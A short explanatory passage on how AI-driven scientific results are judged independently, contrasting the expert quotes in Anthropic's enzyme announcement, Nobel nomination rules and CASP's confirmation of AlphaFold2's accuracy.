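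Outside experts can give an opinion much sooner than the Academy, but a company often chooses which experts to quote. Anthropic's announcement of the enzymes quoted Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, who called the work "genuinely intriguing." Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary.

A company cannot nominate itself for a Nobel Prize, but it may employ someone who can nominate its work, because the Academy accepts proposals from earlier winners of its prizes. Hassabis and Jumper now have that right, and Jumper has announced that he is joining Anthropic. But their proposals would go to the committee along with everyone else's, and the Academy would decide.

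Independent assessment does not have to take decades. CASP's assessors were also independent of DeepMind, and they confirmed AlphaFold2's accuracy in 2020. But they judged only accuracy, and a system could be extremely accurate about proteins of no interest to scientists. The Academy had to decide how much the achievement mattered to chemistry, and by 2024 it could see how biologists had used the predictions.
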